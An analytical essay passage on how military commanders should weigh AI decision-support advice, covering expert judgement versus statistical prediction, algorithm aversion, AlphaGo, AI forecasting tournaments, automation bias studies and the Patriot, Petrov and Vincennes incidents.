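Kahneman and Klein class warfare with poker as highly uncertain but with valid cues, so the best moves reliably improve the odds. They consider the validity of long-term political forecasting close to zero, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A campaign involves both kinds of judgment. A general may be excellent at sensing where the enemy will counter-attack, but no better than a newspaper reader at predicting whether bombing the capital will make the enemy government negotiate. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and believe it is normal among professionals, who often can't tell where their own skill stops.

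People can use valid cues only if they have had the chance to learn them. A sergeant who patrols the same district every day sees hundreds of streets and soon finds out which were dangerous. Even so, his feedback can mislead him. If he treats every village as hostile, he will soon make most of them hostile and seem to have been right. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar case, an early twentieth-century doctor who kept correctly sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he checked patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands in between.

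A general has far less experience to learn from than the sergeant. She may command one campaign in her career, or none. Exercises give her practice, but an umpire or a script supplies much of the feedback. A machine has the same problem on a larger scale. It can fight a million simulated campaigns, but it learns from them how the simulator behaves.

Statistical methods often beat experts, even when the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. Much of the advantage came from consistency, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. In an older experiment, a researcher built formulas that copied how each of 29 clinicians weighted personality test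 scores when diagnosing patients. The formulas almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated.

This should worry an officer who trusts her instincts about which trucks will break down or which recruits will make good pilots, but it is weaker evidence about campaigns. According to Kahneman and Klein, building a useful algorithm takes, among other things, a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of success, and conditions unlikely to change enough to make it obsolete. The clinicians had 861 patients, but there aren't that many comparable wars from which to build an algorithm.

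At the campaign level, neither the general's hunch nor the machine's ranking is based on the kind of experience that would make it reliable. The shortage of data is as good a reason to doubt her dislike of the ranking as to doubt the ranking itself. She does have an advantage if she knows something that nobody put into the system, such as what an allied minister told her at dinner. Johnson sees a broader human advantage. He grants that human decisions in war are far from perfect, but thinks that experience, emotion and culture give people "a sporting chance" of judging clearly amid the confusion. Because this is a claim about results, only a comparison of results could support it.

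### Justifying the use of force

Clausewitz also distinguished courage in the face of physical danger from the courage to accept responsibility, whether before an outside authority or one's own conscience. He observed that many officers who were resolute in junior posts lost that resolve on promotion, once they saw how much harm a wrong decision could do.

Software has no conscience and can't be tried in court, so a person has to answer for what it recommends. The argument against relying on it is that killing people requires a justification that the commander could give to her superiors, to a court or to the families of the dead. That justification consists of the reasons she had when she decided, and "the machine ranked it first" is not such a reason if she can't say why the machine ranked it first. By this argument, she should not use force on advice that she can't explain, even if the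 advice is brilliant. An article in War on the Rocks describes the predicament of commanders who become the agents of an AI system's "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies".

The law of armed conflict also places its duties on people. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines how decision-support systems affect these precautions, using the reported practice of the Israeli armed forces since October 2023. Dorsey and Bo argue that the systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating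 targets, rather than merely assisting as is commonly assumed, and that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can distort human oversight. An officer may then personally approve every strike even though nobody has properly verified the targets.

Lawyers use the term "command responsibility" more narrowly than soldiers do. Soldiers usually mean that a commander answers for everything her unit does. In law, it makes her criminally liable for the crimes of others. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if three things are true:

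- The crimes resulted from her failure to exercise proper control over those forces.
- She knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances.
- She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent them, punish them or refer them for prosecution.

The doctrine of command responsibility applies when a subordinate commits a crime, and software can't commit one. If a system mistakes a wedding party for a convoy and the commander approves the strike, any criminal case against her will normally concern her own decision. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake seldom qualifies. An American tribunal at Nuremberg took this approach in 1948 with the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose troops had laid waste to northern Norway to slow a Soviet advance that never came. The judges convicted him on other charges but acquitted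 him on this one, because he could honestly have concluded from the facts as they appeared to him then that military necessity required the destruction. A commander who follows plausible machine advice in good faith may well have a similar defence, but it would be weaker if she had ignored an obvious way to check the advice.

### The responsibility gap

There might therefore be nobody to blame for the deaths at the wedding. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem a responsibility gap. People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could control it and predict roughly how it would behave. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its maker and operator may both be unable to do so.

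Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in 2007. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who could fairly be blamed. The programmers might have disclosed that the weapon would sometimes choose badly. The commanding officer ordered its use but did not control its choice of target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, since it can't suffer. Sparrow held that waging war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

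Whether this argument applies to a decision-support system, where a person approves the action and could have refused, depends on what she was in a position to know. She can fairly be blamed for a bad strike if she had an hour, the underlying images and a clear account of the system's weaknesses. If she had only a minute and a coloured box on a screen, blaming her would meet the formal requirement to hold someone responsible, but she would fail Matthias's test almost as badly as the operator of an autonomous weapon.

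Some of the responsibility also belongs to the people who design the system. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat use the term "delegated infopolitik" for political and ethical choices that designers build into a system, where the commander can't see them. They argue that these hidden choices break the chain of accountability. An armed force could partly restore accountability by settling in advance who answers for what. The official who certifies a system might answer for its tested error rate, and the commander for using it only under the conditions in which it was tested. This would work best for narrow, repeatable tasks, but nobody could honestly certify an error rate for campaign plans.

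### How blame shapes the choice

Regardless of the law, officers also think about inquiries and promotion boards. Michael Hay, a research psychologist with the US Army, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that this encourages them to follow the machine's advice. A commander who fails after following her own intuition may look negligent or reckless, but if she followed the AI, she can say that she used the most advanced tool available.

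This could lead a commander to follow the plan she thinks is more likely to fail. Suppose she gives the machine's plan a 50% chance of failing and her own a 40% chance. If failure would hurt her career equally in both cases, she should choose her own. But if failing after an override would hurt her three times as much, the expected harm to her career is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, if she overrides the machine and 0.5 if she obeys. A commander who cares only about her career would then obey unless she put her own plan's chance of failure below about 17%.

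Fear of blame can also lead a commander to reject machine advice. In a force where officers lose their careers for having "let a computer decide", failing after following the machine's advice might carry the triple penalty. The same commander would then reject a machine's plan with a 15% chance of failure (expected penalty 0.45) in favor of her own plan with a 40% chance (expected penalty 0.4).

The officer judges the machine's reliability the same way in both cases, and her choices differ only because the penalties do. Her choices can look like faults in her trust, automation bias in one force and algorithm aversion in the other, but training her to understand the software better would not change them.

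Hay argues for this effect but does not measure it in commanders. He cites a study in which people who relied heavily on AI shifted responsibility to others more and spent less time evaluating explanations, but he also says that nobody yet knows how such habits will appear in army units under the stress of combat. The way decisions are recorded could matter a good deal. If a log flags every override but no acceptances, officers will expect to have to defend only their overrides. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose written accounts of command reasoning. If officers had to write them for acceptances as well as overrides, they would also have to justify following the machine's advice.

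### Relying on advice that nobody can fully check

The responsibility argument seems to require more of machines than commanders require of people. Eisenhower launched the Normandy landings on a weather forecast he could not have worked out himself. Commanders act on reports from informants whose names they will never learn, and on the hunches of experienced sergeants. Experts often can't explain their judgments. Kahneman and Klein report that nurses detected infections in newborn babies before blood tests did, but at first couldn't describe how. Babies would have died if a hospital had ignored the nurses until they could give reasons. Researchers had to take the nurses through particular cases to find the signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

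Human advisers differ from programs in several ways. A commander can ask a staff officer how he knows something and see whether he hesitates. According to Kahneman and Klein, weather forecasters and engineers typically resist giving opinions outside their field, whereas a ranking algorithm will rank whatever options it receives. A staff officer who invents evidence also risks his career. These differences give a commander good reasons to check a machine in other ways, for example by testing it on cases with known answers. But an explanation isn't the only acceptable ground for relying on advice. If a machine has been right in 95 out of 100 similar cases, she could give a court that record as her reason for trusting it, and it would often be a better reason than she could give for trusting an informant. She has no such record for a campaign plan, so the demand for an explanation is much harder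 to set aside there, whatever explanations turn out to be worth.

A good track record also shows only that a machine predicts well. If its past estimates of civilian deaths have been accurate, the commander can rely on its next one as she would on a staff officer's, but under Article 57 she must still judge whether the target is worth that many lives.

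## The view that machines may exceed human foresight

People who expect machines to foresee more than officers argue largely from history. They say that calculation has often outperformed the judgment of experienced professionals, and that the professionals resisted it and did harm by resisting. To them, an officer's dislike of a machine's plan looks like another case of this resistance. But to have better strategic insight than a general, a machine would have to predict events more accurately than she can, think of good plans that she would miss, and weigh the outcomes as her government would want. Success at one of these tasks is little evidence of success at the others.

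### The size of a convoy

The best military example comes from the Battle of the Atlantic, in which German submarines were sinking the merchant ships that supplied Britain. These ships crossed in convoys with naval escorts. The Admiralty preferred convoys of about 40 ships and generally forbade any of more than 60. Naval officers had plausible reasons for limiting their size. A large convoy is hard to control, makes more smoke, seems easier to find and offers a submarine more targets.

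The physicist Patrick Blackett led the Admiralty's work in operational research, which applies scientific methods to military operations. His group sorted the convoys of 1941 and 1942 by size. The smaller ones, averaging 32 ships, lost 2.5% of their ships, while the larger ones, averaging 54, lost 1.1%. That comes to about 0.8 ships lost per small convoy and 0.6 per large one.

Such a gap could be misleading, for example if the large convoys had happened to sail at safer times. The scientists therefore broke an attack into steps and looked at how size affected each one:

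- A submarine was about equally likely to find a large convoy or a small one, since either is a speck on the ocean.
- Its chance of getting past the escorts depended on how many escorts there were for each mile of the convoy's perimeter.
- Once inside, it sank about the same number of ships in either case, because even a small convoy held more targets than it could attack.

A convoy should therefore lose about the same number of ships in an attack whatever its size, so a large convoy loses a smaller share. Large convoys also need fewer escorts per ship. If the ships keep the same spacing, doubling their number doubles the convoy's area but lengthens its perimeter by only about 41%. The Admiralty's existing rule of thumb was three escorts plus one for every ten merchant ships, so three convoys of 20 ships needed 15 escorts in total, while one convoy of 60 needed nine.

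Blackett's scientists were slow to believe their own result and spent weeks checking it. Blackett recalled that they finally asked themselves whether they would send their own children across the Atlantic in a large convoy rather than a small one. The Admiralty accepted larger convoys in the spring of 1943, and in the summer of 1944 a convoy of more than 160 merchant ships crossed without a loss.

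At the rates Blackett found, 25 ships were lost per 1,000 sailings in the smaller convoys and 11 in the larger ones. Most of those losses occurred before anyone had tested the Admiralty's preference for smaller convoys, since the navy changed its policy fairly soon after seeing the analysis. The case is good evidence that officers can be wrong about something they have handled for years, and that counting can reveal the error. It is weaker evidence about strategy, because convoys had crossed the same ocean hundreds of times and everyone agreed that a sunken ship was a loss. Also, people rather than a machine thought to ask whether convoy size affected losses.

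Calculation did much worse on a larger question in the same war. In March 1942 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated that bombing could make about a third of Germany's population homeless by the middle of 1943, and he expected this to break the country's spirit. According to C. P. Snow's *Science and Government* (1961), Blackett thought the estimate of destroyed houses was six times too high, and the postwar damage survey found it was ten times too high. Even an accurate estimate would not have shown whether people who lose their homes stop supporting a war.

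### Formulas against clinicians

The best-known civilian evidence for this view comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The book compares clinical prediction, in which an expert studies the facts about a person and forms a judgement, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts using weights taken from past cases. Meehl gathered about 20 studies that tested both methods on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

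In one of these studies, counsellors used interviews, school records and a battery of tests to predict the grades of new students at the University of Minnesota. A formula that used only a student's rank at school and one aptitude score did at least as well.

Later reviews support Meehl, including the review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues combined 67 studies in 2006 and found statistical methods about 13% more accurate on average. The advantage is modest in any one case, but it adds up for an army that selects thousands of pilots or schedules repairs for thousands of trucks.

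Many clinicians still preferred their own judgement. They often objected that group statistics don't apply to individual patients. Meehl answered that a clinician who ignores those statistics will be wrong more often over a career, however unusual each patient seems. Officers who object that every campaign is unique have a stronger case than the clinicians did, because there are so few comparable campaigns.

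Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for broken legs, so anyone who knows about the injury should ignore the prediction. But experts tend to see too many such exceptions. Suppose an officer reverses a formula's yes-or-no answer in 20 cases. In five of them, the exception is real and the formula is wrong. The other 15 are ordinary cases, in which the formula is right 80% of the time. She will get eight of the 20 right, whereas the formula would have got 12.

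Meehl's evidence supports the claim that machines can predict more accurately than professionals when there are many similar cases with known results, but none of the formulas was used to devise a plan.

### Giving up on a model after it errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reports five experiments on one cause of this resistance. In three of them, participants and a statistical model used the same application data to predict how well students had done on a business degree. Some participants first saw how the model's predictions compared with the true results, while others saw this for human predictions, for both or for neither. All of them then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next predictions or on a human's, usually their own. In the other two experiments, the task was to rank American states by their number of airline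 passengers.

In the first experiment, most people who hadn't seen the model make predictions chose it. People who had seen it make mistakes were much less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. Human predictions had 15 to 29% more error than the model's in the business school task, and 90 to 97% more in the airline task. Yet participants lost much less confidence in the human after seeing the human's mistakes than in the model after seeing the model's.

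These results give some support to the view that officers' distrust is a bias. Suppose an officer stops using a targeting aid after it labels a bus as a missile launcher. She may be comparing the aid with a perfect one rather than with the tired analyst who would replace it. If the aid is wrong in 10% of cases and the analyst in 20%, going back to the analyst adds ten errors per hundred cases.

But no enemy was trying to fool the model of student performance. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 10% chance that the enemy has learned to fool the targeting aid, in which case it is wrong half the time. Before she has seen any mistakes, she should expect the aid to be wrong 14% of the time, which is still less often than the analyst. After one mistake, she should put the chance that the enemy can fool it at about 36% and expect it to be wrong about 24% of the time. She would then be right to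 go back to the analyst until somebody had checked the aid. Going back would be a mistake if she had good reason to think that the aid's error rate was still 10%.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. Some of the aversion may therefore come from losing control, so better accuracy alone may not remove it.

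### What move 37 showed

Blackett's analysis and Meehl's formulas improved on choices that people were already making. A machine can also find a strong option that experts would have dismissed, as one did in the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. With its 37th move in the second game, it placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had long considered such a move too generous so early in the game, because it lets the opponent take secure territory along the side. Professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying, and AlphaGo won the game.

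AlphaGo chose its moves using two neural networks and a search. One network, trained first on millions of positions from human games, suggested moves. The other estimated the chance of winning from a given position. The search explored how the game might continue after each promising move. David Silver, who led the research, said the program had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because the search found that the move led to good positions.

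AlphaGo might have won in spite of move 37, so the win doesn't show how good the move was. Stronger evidence that Go experts had been missing good moves comes from a 2023 study, in which Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a later program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human play improved noticeably after programs surpassed the best players, and novel moves became more common. People who had studied the game all their lives had evidently overlooked good ideas that they could use once they saw them.

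AlphaGo won the match by four games to one. It lost the fourth game after Lee played an unusual move of his own, the 78th. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, when it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87. Until then, the estimate would have misled an observer who trusted it. The amateur who beat a later Go program exploited a similar failure.

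Critics object that Go has fixed rules, a board that both players can see in full, and a clear winner. AlphaGo could therefore play millions of games against itself and learn from each result. Part of this objection has weakened, because programs have since beaten professionals at poker, where players hide their cards. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and break alliances. Machines can therefore cope with hidden information and some forms of bargaining. But poker and Diplomacy still have a score that everyone accepts, and a machine can practise them without limit.

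AlphaGo's Move 37 is good evidence that a machine can find strong options that experts would reject, at least where it can practise against a clear standard of success. It doesn't show that a surprising recommendation is probably good. AlphaGo had earned some trust by beating strong players, but when a weak program makes a move that looks like a mistake, it usually is a mistake.

### From Go to strategy

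Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, applied the idea to strategy with two technology executives, Eric Schmidt of Google and Craig Mundie of Microsoft. Their book *Genesis* (2024) compares AI to the polymaths of earlier centuries, who saw connections between fields that specialists treated separately. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay adapted from the book, they argue that AI is free of fear and favour and so offers "a new possibility of objectivity" in strategic decisions.

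Kissinger and Schmidt had already drawn on games in *The Age of AI* (2021), written with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. The book describes AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess and won with sacrifices that human masters would have avoided. Kissinger and his co-authors then ask what should happen if an AI advises a commander-in-chief to sacrifice many citizens to save what it calculates to be a larger number.

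The argument for machine strategists is that leaders in a crisis consider only a few options, and ambition, loyalty and fear affect which ones. A machine, by this argument, has no career to protect and can take in more information than any cabinet. Machines found good moves in Go that centuries of experts had missed, so they may also find good strategies that generals and diplomats have missed. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie still want leaders to use their own judgement in decisions about force rather than simply obey machines, because they consider human judgement essential to using force responsibly.

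The argument is most convincing in its claim that machines could widen the range of options. Staffs drop ideas because a superior dislikes them or because nobody has tried them, and a machine could restore some of these. It is harder to claim that a machine would choose between options objectively. A machine without fear might better predict whether a blockade will hold, but deciding how many sailors to risk for it still takes judgement, and the people who set the machine's objective may also be fearful or ambitious. Extending results from Go to strategy is reasoning by analogy, so the argument also needs evidence from outside games.

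### Forecasting world events

Forecasting tournaments supply some of that evidence, because their questions concern real events. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus is an online platform where people give probabilities for future events and earn points for accuracy. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with humans third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who hadn't been aboard a particular ship. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

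Such bots run on large language models and research a question much as a person would, but faster. Metaculus's own bots use the basic method. Each one searches the internet and prompts its model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. The model makes five forecasts, and the bot combines them. The best commercial systems add data that others can't easily get or debates between several models. Developers can also test a bot repeatedly on past events by showing it only the information available at the time, whereas human forecasters can't practise again on a crisis once they know how it ended.

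The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between ten professionals, chosen for their records, and a team of the ten best bots, which can't see the professionals' forecasts. To score a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026) published the latest score in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

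| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20 means that, on a typical question, the bots gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.25%. The professionals were still ahead in both seasons of 2026, but by margins that could easily be due to chance. There were also too few questions (99 in the spring) to prove that the teams are equal. Individually, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot in the spring, Metaculus reports, but Wilson found that only four did in the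 summer.

A second comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench draws some questions automatically from databases, including one on armed conflict, and others from prediction platforms, where questions more often concern one-off events. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall, and one from the firm Cassi AI ranked above their median forecast on the prediction-platform questions. The institute acknowledges that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

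Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that sample worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, though they normally work in teams. It also argues that many of the questions are more like database look-ups than the problems decision-makers face. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute's own caveats support part of the complaint. Much of the complaint does not apply to the stricter Metaculus comparison, because the professionals there forecast the same questions in the same season and could discuss them with one another. Good Judgment cites those professionals' large lead over the bots, but by 2026 that lead had almost disappeared.

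Its point about copying matters more for strategic insight. In an earlier ForecastBench test, the language model GPT-4.5 produced forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on decisions about American interest rates, in which an AI system did about as well as the market while relying heavily on market-based estimates. A machine that repeats the consensus can be very accurate without providing any insight that the experts lack. Some evidence points the other way. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the forecasting firm Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which would be impossible without disagreeing with the market. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the luckiest of many traders would do well even without special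 insight.

These results suggest that machines can predict events a few months ahead, from mostly public information, about as accurately as very good human forecasters. They don't yet show that machines predict better than the best people. But an officer who dismisses a machine's estimate of whether a ceasefire will last until spring because "software can't understand politics" has an outdated view of what software can do.

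### Why a good forecast is not yet a plan

Forecasting an event is a different task from choosing a policy, as a forecaster who works with Preseen points out in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He finds that decision-makers often don't know what to do with the probability of a single outcome. They also need to know why the outcome is likely, what would change its probability and what else they could do. A commander who learns that the enemy has a 30% chance of attacking next month doesn't yet know whether to reinforce the border, which might deter the attack or provoke it.

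An officer deciding whether to reinforce needs a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of an attack if she reinforces and the chance if she doesn't. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts the author consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the machines were still behind the best superforecasters.

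Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a commander about cause and effect. Suppose that 70% of past ultimatums worked. Governments tend to send ultimatums when they already expect the other side to give way, so the figure partly reflects which opponents they chose to threaten. A machine that applied it to a stubborn enemy would overestimate what the threat could achieve. Medical researchers can separate a treatment's effect from the choice of who receives it by assigning treatments at random, but no government will send ultimatums that way.

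Machine forecasts may still be useful to a staff because they are fast and cheap. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the firm FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars, according to Hindustan Times. Governments have begun to buy such services. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the British start-up Mantic has worked for the British government. A planning staff could request forecasts on hundreds of a plan's assumptions, such as whether a port will stay open or a neighbour will grant overflight, and examine those on which its officers most disagree with the machine.

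Used in this way, the machine would mainly check assumptions in a plan that people had written. Testing whether it can choose a better plan than they would requires wargames and planning trials. If it ever does so regularly, its most valuable advice may also be the hardest to check, because an officer would have to assess a plan that was better than any she could have made.

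## The view that officers trust machines too much

An officer who can't check a machine's plan may approve it anyway. Some critics of military AI worry about this more than about officers who refuse good advice. Kahn (2025), an analyst at CSET, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the real risks come from how people use software and over-rely on it. Armed forces often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in each decision. Kahn thinks the phrase gives a false sense of security, because that person won't necessarily catch the machine's mistakes. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a human rights commission of the US Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times.

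### Why people stop checking

Checking a machine's advice takes time that officers need for other work, and the better the machine gets, the less often a check finds an error. Suppose a thorough check takes five minutes and catches every error. If the machine is wrong once in ten recommendations, an officer finds one mistake per 50 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong once in 100, she spends more than eight hours per mistake.

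An officer will probably check a more accurate machine less often, but that doesn't have to leave her worse off. If she checks 80% of the recommendations from a machine that is wrong 10% of the time, she acts on a wrong one 2% of the time. With a machine that is wrong 1% of the time, that falls to 0.9%, even if she checks only 10% of its recommendations. But 90% of the better machine's mistakes then go uncaught.

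Workload has a similar effect. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and found that people monitor a machine too little when manual tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx cite later evidence, much of it from medicine, that people also over-rely on machines when they have only one task. They add that the bias tends to be stronger when a machine proposes a specific action, as software that ranks courses of action does, than when it only helps with the analysis.

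Jovchevski and his co-authors call the bias "weak" when an operator never looks at the evidence against the machine, and "strong" when she sees that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence. In the strong form, she has already looked at her instruments but treats the machine as a higher authority, so reminding her to look at them would not help.

### The experiment that measured it

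In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment on automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report for NASA.

Eighty students each flew eight short trials on a basic flight simulator. Their most demanding task was to use a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on their aircraft's symbol. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had only the gauges and the map. The other half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this second group that the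 aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events, in two ways:

- On six, it gave no prompt although the instruments showed that the student should act. A student who missed such an event made an error of omission.
- On the other six, it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. A student who obeyed made an error of commission.

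Students with the aid missed 41% of the unprompted events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also obeyed 65% of the false instructions. Almost a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none.

These students underrated the aid, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. A survey would therefore have found them too distrustful, yet they typically obeyed about four false instructions out of six. Airline pilots showed the same gap between opinion and behaviour in another simulator test. Nearly all of them shut down an engine when a false message announced a fire, though they said afterwards that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose one. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots tended to "remember" warning signs that had never appeared, so a crew's account of why it obeyed may be unreliable.

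The aid helped overall: students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, against 83.7 for the others. Skitka's figures imply that students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The aid would therefore do more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as a mistake on one of the other 88. In air defence, shooting down an airliner is far worse than being slow to label one, so an aid that raises the overall score may still not be worth having.

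The participants were students earning course credit, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if they did nothing. Their error rates show that the effect exists, but only tests on military personnel can show how large it is among officers.

### Patriot, Petrov and the Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew checked for the coded signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none. They thought they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. On 2 April another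 Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

Operators followed wrong advice in both cases, but it is less clear that they showed automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues use the shootdowns as an example of it, citing an earlier account in which operators had noticed that some displays were incorrect. But their definition requires evidence against the machine that the operator could have consulted, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The board of inquiry also criticised the rules of engagement and the software's criteria, which were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world.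 Under these conditions, an officer who trusted the machine exactly as much as its reliability warranted might also have fired.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software mistook just one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. The board wanted operators to have more control, but a crew that doubted every warning would also have doubted the nine real ones.

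Stanislav Petrov had grounds for doubt that the Patriot crews lacked. He was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983, when satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the sensors. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on Petrov's recollections, he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and flawed, and the ground radars showed nothing.

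Petrov rejected wrong advice, and warnings of rare disasters generally call for this kind of doubt. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night is one in a million, the chance of a false alarm is one in a thousand, and the system never misses an attack. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is still only about one in a thousand. Nobody could have known the true figures in 1983, though, and Petrov later put his own confidence at about fifty-fifty. His decision is weak evidence about officers in general, because he had trained as an engineer and believed that his colleagues, career soldiers, would have passed the warning on. Even if they had, his superiors could have waited for radar data before acting.

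In the third case, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during a gun battle with Iranian boats, killing all 290 people on board. Data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system, showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. But crew members had identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and they told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The US Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led them to distort the data without realising it. This is close to the opposite of how the case is often told, as one of deference to the machine. In *Wired for War* (2009), for example, P. W. Singer blames a crew that would not challenge Aegis.

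The Vincennes case is closest to the outcome in which people reject correct advice, although Aegis only displayed data and did not recommend holding fire. The crew misread the data or failed to take it in, but nobody decided that the computer was wrong, so it is not a clear case of algorithm aversion either. The display design may have contributed, since the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The navy's review recommended adding this information.

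| Case | What the system indicated | What the operators did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Two friendly aircraft were missiles | Let the battery fire | Wrong advice followed |
| Petrov, 1983 | Five American missiles were on their way | Reported a false alarm | Wrong advice rejected |
| Vincennes, 1988 | The aircraft was climbing | Reported a descent and fired | Right data disregarded |

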